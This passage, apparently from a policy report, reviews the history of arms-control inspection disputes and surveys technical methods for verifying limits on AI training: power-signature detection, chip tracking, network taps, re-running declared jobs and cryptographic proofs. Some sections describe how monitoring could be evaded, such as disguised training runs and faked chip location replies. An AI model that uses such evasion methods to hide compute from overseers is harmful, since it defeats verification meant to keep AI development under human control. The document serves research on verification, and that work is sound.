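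These methods can also help when a government refuses monitoring. It may object to foreign inspectors because they would learn its secrets or because their presence would offend its idea of sovereignty. A monitoring device that reveals less addresses the first objection. Addressing the second requires recognizing the government's equal status, perhaps through identical inspections on both sides or inspections led by the host's own officials. A government with both objections would need both remedies, because each addresses only one.

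An apology does little to move a party in ordinary deadlock, but payments, penalties or new evidence about the danger may still do so. *What Sustains Wars* warns that buying off devoted fighters could backfire, but it also accepts that calculations of advantage play a part in struggles for power and resources. A government's coalition may include both people devoted to a cause and people who weigh advantage, so payments might win over its finance ministry but enrage its nationalists. Making a symbolic gesture first could limit the damage.

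### Whether people hold AI development sacred

The Iranian case shows that some people can come to hold a recent technology sacred after their government has spent years linking it to national independence. Political language about AI sometimes has a similar tone. The US administration has spoken of a need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* quotes this phrase and reports that a clear majority of the 2,000 Americans surveyed agreed.

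But people can call leadership crucial and still be willing to trade it for something else. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead as a result. Most of these voters therefore cannot have held the lead sacred, though the question was about domestic rules, not a treaty with China.

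Most voters do not seem to treat prohibition as sacred. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found in June that most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. A committed minority might still do so, though, and in Iran the backfire effect appeared within a group of only 14 percent. Some people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone may oppose building it whatever the benefits. That could still be an ordinary calculation, since no benefit compensates someone for a death they consider certain. Their objection would be sacred, rather than purely practical, if it remained after they changed their minds about the danger.

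None of these surveys shows that a public holds AI development, or its prohibition, sacred, and none measures a government's values. Chinese officials' talk of AI sovereignty could express a sacred value, a fear of dependence on foreign technology or a bargaining position. Researchers could adapt the Iranian experiment to learn more about the American and Chinese publics. They would ask people in each country whether their country should ever halt frontier development, then show randomly assigned groups the same mutual pause with a payment, a threat of sanctions, recognition of each country's right to develop AI, or nothing added. A further version with inspections would show whether the same people reject both the pause and the inspectors.

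## The historical record of arms control when inspection was refused

Governments that refused inspectors or limits after 1945 risked an arms race or a war, whereas people in an experiment risk little by turning down a deal. Some of these governments later accepted what they had refused. The order of events can rule out some explanations for these changes, but it seldom proves one.

### The Baruch Plan and Open Skies

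In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would inspect nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. An earlier version left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, a US government science office. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first.

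The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's papers to trace the Soviet response to the plan. In October 1946, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. But he did not stop the crash programme to build a bomb that he had launched in August 1945. The UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

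Moscow's offer of inspectors did not bring an agreement closer, so a government's willingness to discuss inspection is weak evidence that it will accept a limit. The case looks like deadlock. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, but he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either. A state that wanted mutual disarmament but expected the other side to cheat would also have built a bomb.

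In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. This "Open Skies" plan would not have limited any weapons. Eisenhower meant it to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament, according to *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as an espionage plot. He later boasted of having many intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union had only a few, so photographs would have exposed a weakness as well as possible targets.

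The United States then took the photographs without permission. The Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* recounts that U-2 spy planes first flew over Moscow and Leningrad in July 1956. Soviet radar detected the flights, but Soviet leaders kept quiet because protesting would have revealed that they couldn't shoot the planes down. On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile hit one. Eisenhower defended the flights as necessary in the absence of an Open Skies agreement, and Khrushchev walked out of a Paris summit where the leaders had planned to discuss a nuclear test ban. Monitoring without consent gave Washington the information it wanted, but both sides lost a chance to negotiate.

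### Three inspections or seven

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. Seismometers could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so negotiators working on a treaty to ban all tests argued over how many suspicious tremors a year inspectors could investigate on site. The offers below come from a chronology in Time and a letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev.

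| Date | Soviet offer | American request |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | Still wanted inspections |
| Late 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10, down from 12 to 20 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | None, but would accept a ban without underground tests | Accepted the narrower ban |

When Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, it said the West wanted to send "NATO spies" into the Soviet Union. Kennedy told Khrushchev he was not sure he fully understood why inspections caused so much difficulty. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* also records a dispute within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections a treaty needed.

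In March 1963, British prime minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union's public acceptance of inspection in principle was "considerable progress", according to the Office of the Historian. The two sides were closer to agreement on inspection than they had ever been, but within five months they stopped trying to reach one.

Several reassuring steps preceded the breakthrough. On 10 June, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The hotline agreement followed on 20 June. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections on 2 July but said that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was possible because it would avoid the issue of inspection. The three governments signed that treaty on 5 August.

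This order of events fits Osgood's GRIT, in which one side makes a conciliatory move and invites the other to respond. But Khrushchev's refusal of inspectors had hardened, and agreement became possible because the treaty was a partial ban that did not need them. The Western powers had long favoured a partial ban as an alternative to a full one, according to ADST (2016), an oral history project on American diplomacy. Moscow had earlier rejected a ban that would have begun with atmospheric tests.

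Khrushchev also had a new reason to want a treaty. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, cabled from Moscow on 18 July that Khrushchev's main preoccupation was the Soviet quarrel with China, according to the Office of the Historian. Harriman thought Khrushchev hoped to isolate the Chinese by persuading as many countries as possible to join the treaty. If Harriman was right, the rivalry with China made the treaty more valuable to Moscow, and Kennedy's gestures may have mattered mainly because they came at the right time.

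The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop either side from developing new warheads. Moscow continued to call for a complete ban and now argued that each country's own seismometers were enough to verify it.

### From satellites to inspectors

The strategic arms treaties of the 1970s also worked around the Soviet refusal of inspection, this time by setting limits that satellites could check. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to hide its weapons from them. The Soviet Union accepted observation from above, which Khrushchev had rejected in 1955, because by 1972 it could not prevent it and had satellites of its own.

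Better cameras were part of the reason, but the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, found that Soviet missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By 1971, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so Washington no longer needed inspectors to distinguish them.

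Moscow became more willing to accept inspectors in the 1980s. In September 1986, 35 states from Europe and North America adopted confidence-building measures in Stockholm. They agreed to give at least 42 days' notice of exercises involving 13,000 or more troops. A state that suspected another of breaking the rules could demand an inspection on the other's territory. The other state could not refuse, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases and lived beside one of its missile plants.

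The INF Treaty came 15 months after the Stockholm agreement, but the earlier history suggests that confidence-building measures had not prepared Moscow for real verification. European states had been announcing large exercises to each other since the Helsinki Accords of 1975, and ten years of these notices did not persuade the Soviet Union to admit inspectors. The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984 and made little progress on inspection until after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

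A change of aims in Moscow explains both agreements better. According to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021), earlier Soviet leaders wanted secrecy partly for military reasons and partly because they feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system. In the mid-1980s, the leadership decided it needed less secrecy. Gorbachev also wanted to reduce the burden of military spending.

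The Stockholm agreement may still have helped on the American side. US officers carried out their first inspection under it in late August 1987, near Minsk, while the US government was deciding how much verification the INF Treaty needed. They could report that the new Soviet leaders had admitted inspectors as promised.

Egel and Vaynman argue that states often negotiate arms control without trusting the other side to comply, though they need to believe that it benefits from the deal. They point out that the United States negotiated and signed the INF Treaty while it was still accusing the Soviet Union of breaking earlier agreements, including by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk.

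### Domestic change as an opening

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that American and Soviet doubts about each other probably made the INF Treaty possible. When President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room on 10 September 1987 to settle the remaining questions about the treaty, they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had similar doubts about Reagan, whom the Iran–Contra scandal and a midterm defeat had weakened.

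Vaynman's argument concerns governments that had been nearly certain how their rivals would behave. A state that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a treaty. If a new leader or unrest in the rival's country makes it less sure, it may take a chance on an agreement with intrusive monitoring, which Vaynman calls "risking". A state that expects its rival to cooperate has no need for a formal treaty, but political change may lead it to ask for one with light monitoring as insurance, which Vaynman calls "hedging".

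A calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to a state if its rival complies, and no deal is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without monitoring and 4 with light monitoring. Light monitoring also subtracts 0.4 from the deal's value, whether or not the rival cheats. Intrusive monitoring subtracts 1.2 but exposes cheating early enough to prevent any other loss.

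| Estimated chance that the rival would cheat | Best choice for the state |
|---|---|
| Below 7 percent | Informal restraint |
| 7 to 20 percent | Agreement with light monitoring |
| 20 to 70 percent | Agreement with intrusive monitoring |
| Above 70 percent | No agreement |

A state will hedge if its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat rises from 5 to 15 percent, but will take the risk if that estimate falls from 90 to 60 percent, even though it still thinks cheating is more likely than not. The rival must also accept the inspectors, which this calculation assumes it will.

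Vaynman tests the idea on agreements between adversaries. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the research, used a dataset covering 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest both made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. As predicted, their effect on the type of monitoring depended on how the two states had regarded each other beforehand.

The book's four case studies are the INF Treaty, the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration by India and Pakistan, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Egypt and Israel had fought a war in 1973. Before they signed their treaty, food riots shook Egypt and an election brought a new party to power in Israel. The treaty set up demilitarised zones with outside monitors. Relations between India and Pakistan had improved modestly before their governments changed. At Lahore they settled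 for lighter measures, such as notice of missile tests, which gave each side some information about the other's missiles but did not restrain either from using its army. Within months they were fighting over Kargil, in Kashmir.

The theory explains why a government might take a chance on a rival, but it is less helpful in explaining why a government that has refused inspectors would admit them. In the Soviet case, Gorbachev's rise made American officials less certain, and he also wanted different things from earlier leaders. New leaders had taken over in Moscow in 1982 and 1984, but no INF agreement followed, so a change of leader was not enough by itself.

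### When the United States refused

Perkovich recounts in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating intermediate-range missiles altogether in the INF talks. The proposal was meant partly to win support in Congress for new weapons, and Gorbachev's eventual consent came as a surprise. Washington had demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but once Moscow seemed ready to accept them, it withdrew the demand rather than open its own sites.

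Narrower inspections were enough because all the missiles had to be gone by a deadline, and finding even one afterward would prove a violation. Officials faced the same problem in the talks on long-range weapons that followed. In February 1988, according to Vaynman, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that they would have to balance how intrusive they required inspections to be against the effect on American security.

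The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so an effective ban would have required inspections. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. The last round failed under the same leaders who accepted inspectors for the INF Treaty, which is strong evidence that new leaders and better relations cannot always overcome a refusal to allow inspections.

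The most consequential American refusal of inspection concerned biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1986, the convention's members agreed to a voluntary annual exchange of information about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody could check the information, so the Soviet government could take part and appear cooperative while leaving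 out the weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats but would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Fixing the first problem would have worsened the second, since visits intrusive enough to catch a cheat would also have revealed more. Daley notes that disputes over export controls also contributed to the failure. The convention still has no standing verification system.

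### Which technologies states can inspect

Biological weapons are hard to inspect partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe generalise from this by separating two features of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a limit requires. The second, which they call integration, is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are more likely to learn about things the agreement does not cover.

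They classified 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Satellites could check the limits. | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Almost no limits. |

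States sometimes accept inspectors even when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, as with nuclear power. A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so satellites are not enough to verify its use. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. West Germany still accepted the inspections, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and officials saw that it would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

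The pattern is persuasive for technologies that changed category. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to tell apart, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Once satellites had many uses, talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. However, the researchers classified each technology by their own judgment, and agreements depend on more than a technology's features, since the superpowers also had different reasons for wanting each limit.

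The study leaves out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, because states gain little from limiting them and rarely try. Including them would have made the evidence for the theory look stronger than it was. Much military AI is software inside another system, so the table may not apply to it. Daley places the large computing clusters that train AI between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are easy to see but serve many purposes.

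### How much verification is enough

Even when inspectors can get in, governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, treats this as a political decision that technical evidence can inform but not settle. For example, scientists can estimate how small an explosion a network of seismometers will detect, but a government has to decide whether a 10 percent chance of missing one is acceptable.

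Opponents of a test ban used this gap. A country could greatly reduce the seismic signal of an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was feasible, but it required suitable rock and difficult construction, and the radioactive gas had to be kept from escaping. Both sides based their arguments on genuine science. Opponents emphasised the conditions under which the method would work and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was too great, while supporters emphasised the difficulties and the consequences of being caught.

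In the long dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, neither number would have made cheating impossible. Better seismology justified some of the American reductions in the number demanded, but each government was also choosing how much risk it could defend at home. An official who opposes any deal can therefore keep demanding stricter verification whenever the technology improves.

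Joint technical work can make inspection harder to refuse. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which scientists from East and West designed a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests. They developed and tested it for two decades, through the worst years of the late Cold War, and negotiators used the results in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. In 1988, the superpowers each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. According to Egel and Vaynman, these joint experiments led both sides to new conclusions about what their instruments could do.

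Governments took part in this work without first promising to accept a treaty, so the approach is useful when one of them refuses inspections. Daley cautions, however, that the Group of Scientific Experts worked within an established system of arms control and took 20 years. Despite the group's success, the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, when opponents again argued that other countries could cheat, and the treaty has never entered into force.

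### Iran's nuclear deal and its collapse

The United States had spent years demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium, which Iran's leaders considered a national right. The July 2015 deal let Iran keep enriching under strict limits. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the enrichment plants and the supply of uranium and centrifuges. In return, foreign governments lifted many of their sanctions.

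The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. This gave other governments more time to respond and left Iran with a programme it could present as a success. Those governments did not formally recognise a right to enrich, but in practice they accepted that Iran would keep doing it. Shortly before the agreement, Iranians had elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani (in 2013), and Washington had become willing to discuss limiting enrichment instead of abolishing it. Sanctions had also damaged Iran's economy, so the concession on enrichment was not the only reason for the deal.

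The nuclear agreement with Iran failed even though the monitoring worked. On 8 May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from it while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Perkovich attributes the withdrawal partly to Trump's belief that he could force Iran to accept a better deal. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. In 2021 it reduced inspectors' access and started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

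In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. American and Iranian negotiators later resumed talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, their third round took place in Geneva less than 48 hours before the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war.

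The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is good evidence that a government may accept strict monitoring if it can keep something it values. But the deal could not protect Iran from a change of government in Washington. It had a "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran broke the rules, but no comparable penalty for the United States if it left. The domestic change that Vaynman describes as an opening for agreements can be temporary, and further domestic change helped to destroy this one.

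Future governments may find it harder to accept inspectors after the United States and Israel bombed Iranian sites that the IAEA had inspected for years. The two countries did not need the inspectors to find these sites. Western intelligence had discovered Fordow, one of the most important, before Iran opened it to inspection. But a government that fears attack will notice that years of inspections did not prevent this one.

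### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's monitoring.

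Russia later offered to respect the numerical limits for at least a year after the treaty expired, but without the treaty's monitoring. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the arms control project Deep Cuts described the offer. Satellite images could have verified part of such a deal, since they show silos, submarines and bombers. They do not show how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors used to check by looking under the missile's cover.

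Part of the American hesitation concerned China, which the treaty did not cover. Chatham House (2026) reports an estimate that China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025. Some American officials believe the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, so they may reject equal limits with Russia no matter how well inspectors could verify them. Better monitoring would address only their doubts about Russian compliance.

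Russia was still refusing inspections when the treaty expired, and neither a new leader nor a reassuring gesture had changed that. The war in Ukraine continued, and each government had political reasons not to seem eager for a deal. Moscow and Washington still had hotlines and other ways to warn each other, but these did not lead Russia to readmit inspectors.

### The cases that left no treaty

Historians know much more about arms control agreements than about failures to reach them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

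Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. They cannot establish this from their data, which cover only signed agreements and so omit cases where rivals trusted each other, felt vulnerable and still signed nothing. The INF Treaty also fits this conclusion poorly, since American officials were arguing about Soviet intentions until shortly before they signed it. That history is easier to reconcile with Wan and colleagues' observation that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating.

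Researchers can reduce the problem by starting from something other than treaties. Vaynman and Volpe began with a list of technologies, including some that states never managed to limit. Vaynman's statistical work compares periods when rivals reached agreements with periods when they did not. Neither method fully captures offers of inspection that officials considered but dropped because they expected a refusal, since the archives contain no rejection of an offer that was never made.

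The missing cases probably make reassurance look more successful than it is, because a friendly gesture that a rival ignored may be recorded only in a diplomatic cable, while one that preceded a treaty is remembered as part of the treaty's history. The record can also leave out successes, since some rivals may trust each other enough to hold back without a written agreement. Vaynman found only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, but nobody knows how many informal understandings there were.

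Soviet records are scarce, which leaves gaps even in the well-known cases. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that states often use negotiations to gain an advantage. A proposal for inspections or disarmament may therefore not reveal what a government wanted. If Soviet records were as full as the American ones, historians might find that some refusals they attribute to secrecy had more to do with the terms of the deal.

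## Technical work on monitoring AI development

Satellites helped to settle the dispute over missile inspections because silos are easy to recognise from above. Large data centres are also easy to see, but a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are serving a chatbot's customers or training a new model. Engineers working on AI monitoring therefore look for ways to find out what the chips are doing while learning as little as possible about anything else.

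Harack and colleagues assessed what is feasible under four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect the prospects to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most methods in their survey still needed years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The unfinished technology therefore matters most when a government refuses access.

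### What outsiders can see

States can photograph construction sites and power lines without permission, and the photographs show only what the host has left in view. Construction also takes months. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) cites about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt one. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that states could reliably find a covert data centre, and several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together.

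An electricity meter can help detect AI training at a data centre, though the host has to let someone attach it. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving customers produces no steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the training rhythm even when it drifts. From five minutes of data, it identified at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

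The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising a training run, and only one evaded the detector. It hid the run from up to 73 percent of five-minute checks, but a full day of checks still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to get the same result.

These results are strong for such a simple instrument, but all the power readings came from a computer simulation. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues mention two methods that measure closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98.2 percent, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87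 percent against disguised versions of the hardest workloads. Both methods require access to individual machines, which a government that refuses inspectors is unlikely to give.

### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings, because the supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrow. Records that follow each chip from the factory to a data centre would show how much compute a country could have acquired. They would also show a rival how much compute that country could mobilise. Such records provide little information about chips that factories sold before tracking began or that smugglers diverted afterwards.

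Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites almost immediately and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Alternatively, servers in several places could check each chip's location remotely by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply returns within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The host reveals only the chip's rough location and does not have to admit inspectors. But anyone who extracted the secret digital key that identifies a chip could fake its replies, and current chips lack the protection to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the survey. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that expects superintelligence built under present conditions to kill everyone.

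A government may not want to say where its chips are before it knows whether talks will succeed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a method for nuclear sites that could also work for data centres. The state makes a complete declaration at the start, in a coded form that it cannot later change, and reveals the entries a few at a time. Inspectors check each batch, and the state can stop if the other side stops. These small disclosures replace a single alarming one, much like the steps in Osgood's GRIT.

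### Records of what the chips did

Once monitors know how many chips a site has, they can ask the operator for a register of every large job and look for chip-hours it doesn't account for. The register reveals how a laboratory divides its effort, and it is of little use unless someone can check it.

One check uses network taps, devices that copy or sample the data passing through a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a system in which tamper-evident taps log random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip or server. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but show less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps that record only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the code, but if the operator later produces the data, anyone can confirm that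 it matches the code. The operator can therefore keep its data secret unless a question arises. The taps provide no evidence about chips that the state never declared.

The chips themselves could also provide evidence of how they are used. Nvidia's H100 has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which program the chip ran. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges this technology better suited to checking single chips than a full frontier training run. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a separate secure processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips.

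The survey also describes a restriction that would make much of the record-keeping unnecessary. A site could link its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger flow of data needed for a training run across several groups. Inspectors would have to see the cables but not the code, so this may be the method in the survey that best suits a government mainly worried about exposing its software.

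### Re-running part of the work

Monitors can test a register by repeating some of the jobs in it. Suppose the register divides three months of work into 10,000 segments, and 5 percent of the entries are false. If monitors repeat 60 randomly chosen segments (0.6 percent of the work), the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 0.5 percent of the entries are false, they need to repeat about 600 segments for the same chance of finding one. The operator has to commit to the register before it knows which segments the monitors will choose, and the fingerprints help with this.

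Repeating a job requires handling its code and data. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a data centre that both sides have examined and that can run private computations, with narrow-purpose verification devices installed at the ordinary sites. Scher and Thiergart consider jointly trusted computing very hard to achieve, since each side would have to rule out hidden flaws in every component. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids the need for it by having each side repeat the work on computers it trusts, then cross-checking the two sets of results under controlled conditions. The host must still ensure that the other side's computers send out only the result.

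Some of this equipment now exists on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo gives no error rates for either project, and both are far smaller than a frontier data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers includes a demonstration that monitors can reproduce a model's answers exactly. Without exact reproduction, small differences between two runs could look like cheating.

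Cryptographers hope to make re-running training unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such proofs could replace the self-reporting that limits on training compute now depend on. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate that requires less computation and lets anyone check what data went into a model while exposing little of that data. For the purposes of a treaty, both are still designs that governments cannot yet install.

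### Inspectors and interviews

Human inspectors can notice things that no sensor was built to record, which helps the monitor but worries the host. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, and neither requires new technology. These methods may be the main way to check limits on research, because a few people with little equipment can develop a new algorithm. MIRI's conference papers list nearly thirty possible ways to check such limits. But employees of a secret state project risk prison if they talk, so their silence is weak evidence of compliance.

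AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, recommends that unusual patterns of computing automatically trigger an inspection. Under earlier treaties, one government had to accuse another before inspectors could investigate, and governments tended not to accuse a country that had a powerful ally.

### A declared run, from notice to response

Daley proposes an agreement under which a jointly governed office would monitor the training runs that each side has to declare. If, for illustration, the threshold for declaring a run were 10²⁶ calculations and a chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours.

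One government announces a run of twice that size at a site with 100,000 chips, names a start date, and hands over fingerprints of the training code and data. The run should take 58 days. After 90 days the site has had 216 million chip-hours available. The declared run accounts for 139 million of them and other jobs in the register for 66 million. The remaining 11 million are about a sixth of what an undeclared run would need, so one cannot have taken place at this site alone. But it could have been split across seven sites with similar gaps, so the office has to add up the gaps across the country.

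A power meter raises an alarm at another site, where the operator has declared 30,000 chips for serving customers. If the office watches 100 sites and each meter has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm every day, it should expect about 37 false alarms a year. If the chance that this site was hiding a training run was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, the alarm raises it to a little under one half, given the 87 percent detection rate from the simulation. A second alarm the next day may add little, because a harmless machine whose power use fluctuates like a training run's would set off the meter every day.

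To get different evidence, the office asks the operator for the data behind a random set of fingerprints and repeats those jobs. If the results don't match the fingerprints, or if the operator refuses, the office requests access to the site. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that the parties agree on this sequence beforehand and always end it with a finding of either technical error or malice. Monitoring won't deter cheating if every anomaly can be passed off as a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if monitors treat every malfunction as cheating.

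The 30,000 chips would need 96 days to reach the threshold. If the investigation takes 30 days, the other government still has about two months to respond. Daley suggests that the response start with stricter inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. If the finding comes after the operator has trained and copied the model, the other government learns of the training too late to prevent it. A fast procedure for gaining access for an investigation may therefore matter more than a slightly more accurate meter.

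### Better analysis and better spying

A rival could study the data from these methods for purposes other than verification. Daley warns that AI systems that detect prohibited runs can also draw conclusions from reports that look harmless. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's chips are. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and published research, these reports and records could reveal when the next model is due. The host also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might extract from data the rival has kept for years.

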